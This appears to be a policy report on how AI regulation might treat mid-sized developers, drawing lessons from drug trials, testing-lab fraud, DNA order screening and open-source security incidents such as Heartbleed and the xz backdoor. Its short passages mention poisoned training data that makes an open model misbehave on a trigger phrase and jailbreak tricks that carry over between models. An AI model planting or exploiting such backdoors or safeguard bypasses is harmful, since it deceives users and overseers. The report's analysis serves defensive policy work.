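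The same story shows the danger of having so few companies involved. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord and sent it round before the meeting, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. The result was a one-page document with no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The small number of companies didn't guarantee full participation, since Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

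A regulator could probably supervise both the five giants and 15 mid-sized developers. California would receive 80 summaries a year instead of 20. With more expert staff it could still check them, but it couldn't do the same for the hundreds of thousands of open models on Hugging Face. Having fewer mid-sized developers would therefore save officials little work, while supervision would become much harder if those developers broke up into small projects.

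Checking whether reports are true is much harder than reading them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Transparency is easy to require, but firms can neglect a reporting duty that nobody enforces, as happened with American law on drug trials. Illinois's audits are a more serious check, and only the largest developers will have to pay for them.

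### Thresholds that stay still

A fixed computation threshold tends to catch more developers each year because training gets cheaper and budgets grow. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, not counting staff, failed runs or experiments. If the cost per operation fell by 30% a year, these figures would drop to about $5 million and $48 million in three years. Prices don't always fall, and chip rents rose in 2026, but a developer can also cross a threshold by raising more money. If a developer's largest run grew fourfold each year, it would go from 2 × 10^25 operations to 10^26 in 14 months.

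The newly covered firms are likely to be smaller than those already covered, so a fixed cost would take a larger share of their revenue. If meeting the EU's duties for systemic risk cost $5 million a year, another invented figure, that would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualised revenue and about 2% of Cohere's. It would be 25% for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, whose investors may have planned to spend that money on chips.

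California's revenue test protects a firm like this from the heaviest duties even if its model passes 10^26 FLOP. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no such test. A European start-up whose model would land just above the threshold could stop training early, adapt another developer's model or try to convince the Commission that its own model poses no systemic risk. If enough start-ups chose to adapt other developers' models, fewer would enter the middle tier.

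Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a model that stays below the threshold in 2028 could be more dangerous than one that passed it in 2025. The law can cover more developers and still miss more of the models that could do serious harm. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 partly illustrates the problem. Its gains in coding came from extra post-training, which California counts towards its threshold, but the number of operations is a poor measure of what the model learned.

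Raising a threshold would spare new entrants and keep regulators focused on the leaders, but it would also exempt older and smaller models that are no less dangerous than before. Tying duties to tested abilities would be more accurate, but developers or regulators would have to run the tests before they knew which duties applied. Much of that cost could be avoided by giving every model above 10^25 FLOP a cheap screening test and fully evaluating only those that score well. Mid-sized developers would gain most from such a rule, since the largest labs already run full evaluations and small projects rarely train models that large.

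## Evidence from drug companies and biotechnology

The drug industry has few mid-sized firms, yet even its smallest firms test their products for years, because nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the trial results and approved it. Most AI models need no such approval. Drug and biotechnology companies also have some responsibilities that approval does not depend on, such as publishing trial results, and small organisations do much worse at meeting these than large ones.

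### A thin middle

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. The drugs at these stages, and those waiting for approval, make up the industry's pipeline.

The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that sells data to drug companies and runs trials for them, counts drugs by the size of the company developing them. It classes companies as large if they sell more than $10 billion of prescription drugs a year, mid-sized if they sell $5–10 billion, and small if they sell $500 million to $5 billion. "Emerging" companies sell less than $500 million or spend less than $200 million on research and development. On revenue alone, Z.ai would count as small and Cohere as emerging. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Emerging Biopharma Companies*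 reports the institute's figures for 2018.

| Size class | Companies | Combined revenue | Products in development | Products per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 25 | $637 billion | 1,845 | 74 |
| Mid-sized | 9 | $50 billion | 181 | 20 |
| Small | 74 | $159 billion | 446 | 6 |
| Emerging | 3,212 | $139 billion | 8,572 | 3 |

Much of the apparent gap in the mid-sized row comes from how the size classes are drawn, as it did in Tybout's table of employment. The mid-sized class covers a single doubling of sales, from $5 billion to $10 billion, while the small class covers more than three doublings, with about 22 companies in each doubling. Even so, the 83 companies in the two classes together earned only 21% of the revenue and had about 6% of the products.

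The IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2023* (2023) gives the most recent breakdown of the pipeline by company size. In 2022, emerging companies had two-thirds of the drugs between Phase I and approval, up from one-third in 2002, while large companies had 23%, down from 48%. That leaves about 10% for companies in between, roughly half their share in 2002. The decline is less obvious in other counts. DCAT reports that the small and mid-sized shares stayed fairly steady from 2003 to 2018. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2024* (2024) reports that small and mid-sized companies together started 11.3% of trials in 2023, compared with 13% in 2014.

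Emerging companies have kept growing, and they started 68% of all trials in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). They gained share mostly from the largest companies, whereas in AI the largest companies' share of computing power is rising.

Citeline's *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (2026), from another data company, counts 7,057 companies with drugs in development, of which 2,976 have only one. Over the past year, the ten largest pipelines and the companies with one or two drugs both gained share, which Citeline interprets as "a squeeze of medium-sized firms". But Citeline had just removed thousands of early-stage drugs with no recent news from its list, so some companies may have gone from three listed drugs to one without having changed.

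### How small firms get their drugs tested

Most emerging companies have no product to sell yet and depend on investors' money. They have three main ways to bring a drug to market. A company can license the drug (sell another firm the right to develop or sell it), sell itself to a larger company, or take the drug through approval and launch it alone.

The third route has become common. Emerging companies launched 126 of the 273 new drugs that reached the American market from 2020 to 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025). But they often don't stay independent. Of the 176 emerging companies that launched a new drug in the United States over the past decade, 58 were later bought by larger companies, 21 licensed the drug out, and 69 kept it and stayed in business. Small firms also make many deals with each other. The IQVIA Institute's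 *Progress in Recapturing Momentum in Biopharma Innovation* (2025) counted 1,016 research deals for 2024, more than half of them between two emerging companies.

Few firms of this size can run a large trial themselves, so most hire contract research organisations, such as IQVIA, to recruit patients, collect data and prepare documents for regulators. IQVIA's *Emerging Biopharma*, a sales page, offers small firms its staff and data "without the cost and complexity of building large internal teams". IQVIA therefore profits from the growth it reports. When it calls emerging companies "engines of progress", it is partly praising its customers, so its counts are more trustworthy than its praise.

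Contract research lets a small drug company pay for evaluation capacity it could never afford to own. An AI developer with 50 staff could in principle do the same, but its investors have less reason to fund the tests. Investors pay for drug trials because a drug is worth little without the results. Good Phase II data raise the price a larger company will pay for a licence, and good Phase III data can win approval. A test for dangerous capabilities usually doesn't raise an AI model's price, and a bad result could delay its release. A model may even be worth more to some customers because it is dangerously good at hacking, whereas a drug that fails its trials is nearly worthless.

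The drug industry shows that testing can continue without a strong middle tier if the law requires it of everyone. It also shows how slow a mandatory approval process can be. IQVIA reports that drugs that began at emerging companies took a median of 14.3 years from first patent to launch. Much of that time goes on research and on waiting to see what happens to patients, which has no equivalent in AI. Even so, a one-year approval process would last longer than the commercial life of most models.

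### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Hiring an outside tester also has risks. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest American firms that tested chemicals on animals for other companies. Drug and pesticide makers sent its reports to regulators as evidence that their products were safe. A faulty watering system had soaked one of its animal rooms so badly that technicians called it "the Swamp". In 1976, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to look closely at the firm's records. They found that staff had replaced dead animals without noting it and had reported measurements that nobody had made.

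The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates pesticides, later rejected more than two-thirds of the laboratory's studies that it reviewed. In 1983, a jury convicted three former executives of fraud.

The laboratory seems to have taken on far more work than it could do properly. Its clients had little reason to look for problems, since they were paying for a clean report on time. Regulators saw only the finished report. The false results therefore went undetected for years, although several large companies and two federal agencies had relied on them.

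The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. Each study needs a written plan and a named director responsible for it. A quality unit independent of the study's staff must inspect the work. The laboratory must keep its raw data and tissue samples and let government inspectors in, and it can be disqualified if it breaks the rules. The rules cover companies' own laboratories too, because the FDA had also found serious problems in animal studies at the drug company G. D. Searle.

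AI has no equivalent rules for evaluators, and some of the conditions that allowed the fraud are present. The developer chooses the tester, often pays it, and wants the result quickly. There is no evidence of fraud by any AI evaluator. A milder failure is more likely, in which an overworked team runs fewer attempts than it should and the developer does not ask about it.

Checking AI tests would be much easier, though. Nobody can quickly repeat a two-year study on rats, but an inspector could rerun a sample of hacking tests in days if the tester had kept the software, the transcripts and the exact version of the model. Laboratory rules check whether a tester did what it reported, not whether it ran the right test, so an evaluator could keep perfect records of a test that was far too easy. Record-keeping also adds a fixed cost, which would be hardest on small evaluators.

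### Publishing trial results

A 2007 law requires sponsors, the organisations that start and control trials, to post the results of certain American trials on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of taking the last main measurement. A rule in force since 2017 settled which trials the law covers and let the FDA fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) uses a download of the register to identify every trial whose results were due by September 2019. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) does much the same for the EU, which also asks for results within a year.

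| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with results due | 4,209 | 7,274 |
| Results posted, including late ones | 63.8% | 49.5% |
| Results posted on time | 40.9% | not measured |
| Odds ratio for posting, companies against non-commercial sponsors | 1.6 | 23 |
| Odds ratio for posting, sponsors with the most trials against those with the fewest | 17 | 18 |

In the EU, the quarter of trials from the least active sponsors, with no more than ten trials each, had a reporting rate of 18.4%. The rate was 77.9% for the most active sponsors, with at least 274 trials each. The odds of posting results, meaning the chance that a sponsor posts them divided by the chance that it doesn't, were therefore 0.23 and 3.5, a ratio of about 16. The ratio rises to 18 after allowing for other differences, such as whether the sponsor was a company, so universities that run few trials and neglect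 the paperwork don't fully explain the gap.

Universities and other non-commercial sponsors posted only 11.0% of their results in the EU, compared with 68.1% for companies. In the United States, trials sponsored by the federal government had the lowest rate of posting on time, 31.4%, and a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help. This is plausible, because a company with 500 trials has staff who post results every week, while a researcher with one trial has to learn the system to use it once.

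A mid-sized AI developer that releases two major models a year is more like the researcher. If a state extended its reporting duties to such firms, many would probably file late or not at all, even with nothing to hide. Templates and a shared filing service could fix much of this cheaply, because posting a result costs far less than producing it.

Enforcement is also a problem. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record that it had collected any. An FDA official told them that the agency preferred voluntary compliance. Companies were good at meeting the deadline, but when they missed it, their results were more likely to stay unpublished than those of other sponsors, which suggests that they cared more about meeting the deadline than about the duty to report.

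Drug companies almost always run the required trials, without which they can't sell a drug, but they often fail to post the results and can carry on as before when they do. The comparison is rough, since many of the sponsors on these registers never planned to sell anything. Still, the AI laws now in force in the United States look much more like the rule on posting results, because a missing report doesn't stop a release.

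Regulators also need to know that a report is due. In the EU register, 29.4% of trials listed as finished had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their sponsors were late. AI regulators could easily have the same trouble with thresholds based on computing power, because developers rarely disclose how much they use.

### One product and no alternative

A small firm may also test its product properly but give the result too little weight. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared mature drug companies with early-stage ones, which had not yet successfully developed a drug. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies.

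Early-stage firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising and fewer of their drugs went further. Worse drugs alone would not explain this, because firms with worse drugs should abandon more of them after Phase I, and these firms abandoned fewer. The pattern was stronger among early-stage firms with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, even when doing so would have been better for shareholders.

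Cash could let a drug company's manager run a trial that shareholders would be better off without. Suppose the next trial costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of leading to a drug worth $300 million. On average it returns $30 million, so shareholders should expect to lose $20 million. A mature company would drop the drug and spend the money on a better one. If a one-drug firm dropped it, the firm would have to close, whereas going ahead would give its manager two more years of salary and a small chance of success. Investors can refuse if the manager has to ask them for the $50 million, but the manager doesn't have to ask if the firm already has the money.

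Founders who truly believed in their drug might have made the same choices, since Phase I trials provide little evidence of whether a cancer drug works. The study is also old and covers only one kind of medicine. Research on a related question, whether firms license out worse drugs than they keep, is mixed. *A Breath of Fresh Air* (2009) cites one study in which licensed drugs were more likely to succeed and two in which they did worse. But IQVIA still finds lower success rates at emerging companies, which compensate with simpler and faster trials.

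Many mid-sized AI developers are in a similar position to the one-drug firm. Google could delay a Gemini model for six months and rely on its advertising revenue, but Moonshot depends heavily on its Kimi models. Several of these developers have also just raised billions, so they don't need to go back to investors before each release. That money would pay for more testing, but on this evidence it might also make a bad result easier to ignore.

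An AI developer can retrain a worrying model or add safeguards, while a drug company can do little to change a molecule that has already entered trials. Caution therefore means a delay for the AI developer rather than the end of the firm, though added safeguards do little for an open-weight model.

However, an overoptimistic drug company must eventually satisfy a regulator. Its weak drug fails in Phase II or Phase III, and the harm falls mostly on shareholders and on patients in the trial. A developer can release a dangerous AI model straight to the public, and the model can sell well. So for developers with a single important product, who decides what happens after testing may matter more than how much testing they do. A government institute could see the results before release, and its staff's salaries would not depend on them.

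### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis is a better parallel for the spread of voluntary practices, because no regulator has to approve each sale. A customer uploads a genetic sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. To stop anyone from ordering parts of a dangerous virus, many companies use software to compare each order with known pathogens and toxins. They also check who the customer is.

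Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, before the American government had published any guidance specific to their business. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, they agreed on a shared protocol for screening sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders to the authorities. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, and it was also voluntary.

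The consortium has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That would be impressive for a practice no law required, and better than mid-sized AI developers managed with safety frameworks. But the estimate is the consortium's own, and it measures capacity, so it could be accurate even if most small companies had never joined.

Some companies outside the consortium also screen orders, but they don't have to tell anyone whether they do. Screening has a fixed cost because someone trained in biology must review the orders that the software flags, most of which are harmless. A company that doesn't screen can charge less and fill orders faster. Shared safety services have removed part of this cost. Two non-profits, SecureDNA and IBBIS, offer free screening tools, though a small company still needs someone to decide what to do about a flagged order.

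Membership is also weak evidence of how well a company's screening works. In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, after disguising the sequences in fairly simple ways. Thirty-six of the companies, including consortium members, sent them. The test was deliberately hard and doesn't show that an undisguised order would have got through, but it was far more informative than a list of members. An AI regulator could run similar tests by buying access to models under an assumed name and trying to get dangerous help.

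When someone finds a flaw in a shared tool, one fix can protect many users at once. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed variants of toxins could get past screening software. Several suppliers had already improved their software by then, and each improvement could protect all of a supplier's customers. If small AI projects relied on a few shared filters or test sets, a fix could reach them in the same way, but they would also share any weakness nobody had noticed.

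The United States briefly went beyond voluntary guidance. An April 2024 framework required anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from suppliers that screened. This put pressure on suppliers through their customers. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that extending the requirement to all federal research funding would spread screening quickly. It also urges Congress to put the requirement into law, because a change of administration could otherwise undo it.

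The executive order behind the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening was revoked in January 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. In May 2025, a new order told agencies to revise or replace the framework. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, still describes the replacement as yet to come. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the way forward uncertain.

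Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on gene synthesis screening in January 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. In June, researchers and former White House officials were still calling for mandatory screening in an open letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Seventeen years after the consortium began, American screening is still mostly voluntary.

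Influencing companies through their customers could also work in AI. A government could buy models only from developers that publish tests for dangerous capabilities. Mistral and Cohere sell to governments, so they would have a strong reason to comply. The condition would have much less effect on a developer whose users mostly download its weights for free, and none on a small group of volunteers who sell nothing.

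A DNA company can also refuse a suspicious order and still fill the next one, but a developer that releases open weights can't screen requests this way. Open weights are more like a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA. But the manufacturer can design the machine to check each sequence before making it, whereas people who download a model can remove any such check.

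## Evidence from software security

Software is the closest parallel to open-weight AI. A few large companies such as Microsoft and Google make much of what people use, while many volunteer projects publish code that anyone can copy and change, and much of the internet runs on that code. Most programs need no regulator's approval before release. Foundations, software distributors and security researchers do some of the work that a mid-sized firm would do for itself, but they depend heavily on being able to fix a product after people have downloaded it.

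### Rivals and patching speed

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that gives attackers a way in, and a patch is an update that fixes it. The time a firm takes to release a patch is a reasonable measure of how much effort it puts into security after a sale.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) tested whether competition makes software vendors patch faster. Several vendors often share a flaw, for instance because they built the same code into their products. The study estimated the effect of competition by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. Vendors patched faster when more rivals in their own market shared the flaw, and also when more vendors in other markets did.

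The conference version, Arora, Forman and colleagues' *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), reports that competition for customers brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because users compare similar products and punish the slowest vendor. The threat of disclosure brought them forward by about 24 days, since attackers can study one vendor's patch to find the flaw and then attack other vendors' unpatched products.

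A firm with 10% more sales of a product also patched it about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a firm with ten times the sales would patch about 60 days sooner, so being small could delay a patch by as much time as competition saves. Two equal firms that merged would patch about 18 days sooner from being larger, but might lose some of the 52 days because they would have one fewer rival.

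*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found the opposite effect of competition in web browsers. Among 586 browser flaws found between 2007 and 2016, patches came about five days earlier when one fewer firm was competing. The benefit was smaller when the firm with the flaw dominated the market.

Jo's economic model offers an explanation. Browsers are free, so firms compete on quality, and each firm's share of users depends on how secure its browser is compared with the others. If no users are permanently loyal to one browser, the security that each of *n* equal firms chooses is proportional to √(*n* − 1)/*n*. This expression equals 0 for one firm, 0.5 for two, 0.43 for four and 0.3 for ten. A monopolist has no rivals to win users from, while a firm with nine rivals can win only a small share of users however much it spends. Loyal users further weaken the incentive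 to improve security, because they stay whatever the firm does.

Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the result may largely reflect how Microsoft's patching changed over the decade, although Jo tried to control for differences between publishers and trends over time. The published version, Jo's *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same conclusion. Patching speed also doesn't measure how many people each flaw exposes. DFRLab's *Homogeneity and Concentration in the Browser* (2023) points out that attackers need to target only a few programs when most people use the same ones.

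Arora and colleagues counted vendors that shared a flaw, using data from 2000 to 2003, whereas Jo counted firms in a single market. Neither study supports leaving security to one dominant supplier. But five giant AI labs already compete with each other, so one more mid-sized developer would probably do little to make them fix problems faster.

The disclosure effect may matter more for AI, because a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on others. If Anthropic blocks the trick and describes it publicly, people will try it on Mistral's models, which gives Mistral a reason to block it quickly, at least in the versions on its own servers.

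### Security practice and company size

The best-known survey of how companies build secure software is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which began in 2008 and records which of nearly 130 activities each company carries out. Black Duck's *BSIMM trends and recommendations* describes the aim as telling companies what others do without prescribing what they should do. BSIMM is in effect an organised attempt to spread norms among companies.

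The organisations in the BSIMM survey choose to take part, and most are very large. The sixteenth edition covers 111 organisations with more than 223,700 developers, according to MSP Channel's *BSIMM16*. That averages about 2,000 developers each, several times the entire staff of a typical mid-sized AI developer. Participants in an earlier edition included HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Black Duck, which publishes the survey and sells security products, bases it on companies that already have successful security programmes. The survey therefore can't show what an ordinary mid-sized software firm does, let alone a volunteer project.

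The largest participants tend to score best. In an early edition, the top 11 companies averaged about 10,000 developers each. But they had also been running security programmes for nearly seven years, and companies with older programmes generally did more. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from experience, which most mid-sized AI developers haven't had time to gain.

A survey like BSIMM could still be useful in AI. BSIMM's assessors interview companies and publish combined results, so a company can admit a weakness without making it public. Unlike the scorecards, a confidential survey could distinguish a firm that tests but doesn't publish the results from one that doesn't test, if enough mid-sized developers took part.

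### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that programmers build into their own software to encrypt traffic between computers. LinuxInsider reported that by 2014 it was the most widely used encryption software on the web and that most major commercial firms relied on it.

Very few people maintained OpenSSL. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* reports that 11 developers donated much of their time and that the foundation handling the project's contracts had one full-time employee. Steve Marquess, the foundation's president, told CNN that the developers' combined work amounted to perhaps two full-time jobs, according to a copy of CNN's report on the BreachExchange mailing list. The foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never earned more than $1 million in a year from consulting and support. Companies paid for features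 they wanted, but nobody paid for audits or extra code review.

One of the contributors, Robin Seggelmann, wrote code for a "heartbeat", a short message that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The second computer sends the same message back. The sender states how long the message is, and Seggelmann's code didn't check that this was true. An attacker could send a single word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the word plus whatever was next to it in the receiving computer's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

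Seggelmann told The Register (2014) that a second OpenSSL developer reviewed the code and also missed the mistake. The code went out to users in 2012. Two years later, researchers found the flaw, which became known as Heartbleed.

eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* reports that donors at first gave OpenSSL only $9,000 after the news broke. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time developers. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $900,000 a year, or $900 from each of America's 1,000 largest companies. Many of those companies depended on OpenSSL, but each could use it without paying, which is the same problem as in the earlier shared-testing calculation.

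The Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded largely by technology companies, eventually organised a shared fund. xstore's *Heartbleed finally results in some resources for OpenSSL* (2014) describes a three-year initiative worth about $4 million for underfunded open-source projects. At the same assumed salary, that would pay for about nine developers across all the projects it supported. The fund was a big improvement for OpenSSL, but very small compared with the value of the software that depended on projects like it.

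A mid-sized firm of three hundred people selling encryption software would probably have had more than one person check code that handled its customers' passwords, and it would have had revenue to pay them. The case doesn't show that such a firm would have caught the mistake, since large companies miss flaws of this kind too.

### The xz backdoor

Ten years later, someone nearly planted a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in a large share of the world's servers. The backdoor was in XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The project still had an unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Tidelift's *xz backdoor hack* recounts that he had called it an "unpaid hobby project" and written that his ability to care for it was limited.

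A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent two years sending mostly harmless improvements. Meanwhile, accounts with no history complained and pressed Collin to take on another maintainer, according to the Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software*. Collin gave Jia Tan that role. In February 2024, Jia Tan added hidden code that would have let anyone with the right encryption key run commands on affected computers.

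CyberScoop's *Zero trust* describes how a developer noticed that a test version was behaving oddly and found the backdoor in XZ Utils before most systems had installed it. The developer, Andres Freund of Microsoft, had been investigating slow logins. No institution had assigned anyone to check XZ Utils, so catching the attack depended on luck as well as skill.

The shared fund set up after Heartbleed helped projects whose importance was already obvious, mainly by paying for developers and audits. It didn't give every important project a second trusted maintainer or check the identity of new contributors. In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA treats burnout among maintainers as a continuing risk to the whole system.

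More money alone might not have prevented the XZ backdoor. Jia Tan was offering, for free, exactly the help that maintenance funding is meant to buy, and a fund that paid active contributors without checking who they were might have paid Jia Tan. Some developers think more money would have been enough. Optimized by Otto's *Heartbleed and XZ backdoor learnings* argues that both failures had the same root cause and that basic funding for maintenance would fix it. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly similarly calls Collin's burnout a decisive factor. A salary might well have made Collin less tired and better able to resist pressure.

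Many projects have the same weakness. Tidelift's *Recap life as an open source maintainer after xz* describes a survey in which 44% of maintainers worked alone, 44% had experienced burnout, and 58% had quit or considered quitting. Tidelift sells companies support for open-source software and pays some of the maintainers, so it has a reason to publicise the problem. Projects can also fall idle while people still depend on them. A 2024 report from Synopsys, which sells software audits, found that 49% of the applications it examined contained open-source code with no new development in two years.

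The workload is also growing. In *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026), security researchers say AI is helping them find more flaws than ever. The US government opened a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerability reports in July 2026. It can sort reports and pass them on, but someone who understands the code, at many projects a single volunteer, still has to check each one and write a fix.

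Small open-weight projects could suffer an attack like the one on xz. A helpful contributor could add training data that makes a model behave badly whenever it sees a particular phrase. Finding this behavior might be harder than finding Jia Tan's code, because reviewers can't read billions of parameters line by line as they can a program.

### Who fills in for mid-sized firms

Foundations employ people and hold money for projects that have no company behind them. Since Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation has also set up the Open Source Security Foundation, which works to find and fix weaknesses in important code. The proposed consortium to fund an open AI model would be similar, although training a competitive model costs far more than maintaining a software library.

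Commercial distributors such as Red Hat and Canonical package thousands of volunteer projects into a version of Linux, sell support for it and send fixes back to the projects. Some of these distributors are, or once were, mid-sized firms, so the software industry hasn't entirely replaced its mid-sized firms.

Major distributors also get early warnings. Marquess told Krebs on Security (2015) that OpenSSL gave advance notice of security fixes only to the major operating system vendors, because attackers can use the information too. Even customers who paid OpenSSL for support didn't get it. A smaller software company therefore had to wait for the public announcement, then update its products while attackers were studying the same patch.

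The groups that repackage other developers' open-weight models are the beginnings of a distribution system for open-weight AI. They could pass on warnings and withdraw bad versions from their own pages. But unlike Linux distributors, which in effect sell a guarantee of safety when they promise security updates, these groups don't sell a guarantee that a model is safe, so they have less reason to pay for testing.

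Coordinated disclosure is cheaper than either of these. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Jo lists typical deadlines of 90 days at Google's Project Zero, four months at the Zero Day Initiative and six months at iDefense. A volunteer project gets free outside testing, and even a company as large as Microsoft knows that the public will find out if it doesn't respond.

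*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, describes a study in which vendors patched faster when the public learned of a flaw at the same time as they did. Vendors also responded faster when the report came from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems. Open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, so small or informal projects aren't always slow. But many open-source projects have large communities or corporate support, and a lone maintainer may still take a long time.

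### The open-source software steward

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Duties under the act depend on a person's or organisation's role, because applying all the rules to volunteers could have driven many projects away, as the GDPR seems to have done to small apps. The act creates a legal role for organisations that support software without selling it.

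| Role | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A company that sells internet routers | Meet the security requirements, fix flaws, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Open-source software steward | A foundation that supports a library companies use | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | None |
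| Contributor | A volunteer who sends code to someone else's project | None | None |

The figures for fines come from BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. The European Commission describes the regime as "light-touch". Regular releases or donations from companies don't by themselves make a free project commercial.

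An individual such as Collin can't be a steward, so a one-person project like XZ Utils has none unless an organisation adopts it. To partly make up for this, the act requires manufacturers that build open-source components into their products to take reasonable care to check them. If they find a flaw, they must tell the maintainer, deal with the problem and, where applicable, share their fix. The Commission can also set up voluntary security assessments for open-source software, which users, manufacturers or public bodies could pay for.

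Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Sources differ on when stewards must start reporting. TechTarget includes them in the September 2026 deadline, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) applies it to "all entities". But *Art. 24 CRA*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives December 2027 as the start date for the article containing stewards' duties. The Commission published guidance in July 2026, but it runs to more than 80 pages, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which is a lot for a foundation with one employee to read.

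A similar role could suit organisations that maintain open-weight models without selling them, such as Ai2. These stewards could be required to publish a testing policy, warn users about serious problems and report incidents, without risking a ruinous fine. Those duties would be a modest burden even for a small non-profit. But a steward that ignored them would face little punishment, and much of the danger comes from commercial developers like Moonshot and Z.ai, which would be closer to manufacturers than to stewards.

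### Fixing a flaw or recalling a model

Software patches don't reach everyone who needs them. The WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals in England in May 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. A 2014 article in ACM Queue estimated that hundreds of thousands of devices would never get the fix for the Heartbleed flaw. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) studied medium and large American organisations over 18 years and found that some didn't update even after news of a severe flaw. The cost of updating explained part of the difference between organisations that updated and those that didn't, but much of it remained unexplained.

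*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports a median of 1,668 days, over four and a half years, to remedy critical flaws. The slowest browser patch in Jo's data took 302 days, so the two studies are probably measuring different things, but releasing a patch is clearly only part of remedying a flaw.

Patching works much better for software than it could for open-weight models, because the people who install a patch usually benefit from it. If 95% of organisations update a vulnerable program, most potential victims are safer. But the public may be hardly any safer when 95% of the people who downloaded a dangerous model replace it with a safer version, because anyone planning to misuse the model will keep the old one. Even one person who keeps it can misuse it and share it with others.

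A patch for a dangerous ability is also much harder to define. OpenSSL's developers could fix Heartbleed by adding the missing length check, and anyone could confirm that the fix worked. A model's ability to break into computers comes largely from the same training that makes it good at programming, so developers have no comparable line of code to fix, and removing the ability could ruin the model for security teams. A closed developer can at least withdraw the model while it looks for a solution.

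Coordinated disclosure also needs to start before a downloadable model is released. If someone announced after release that the model can help with a biological weapon, the developer could not fix the existing copies, and dangerous people could learn which model to use. Before release, the developer could still withhold the weights or warn the people who would have to deal with the consequences.

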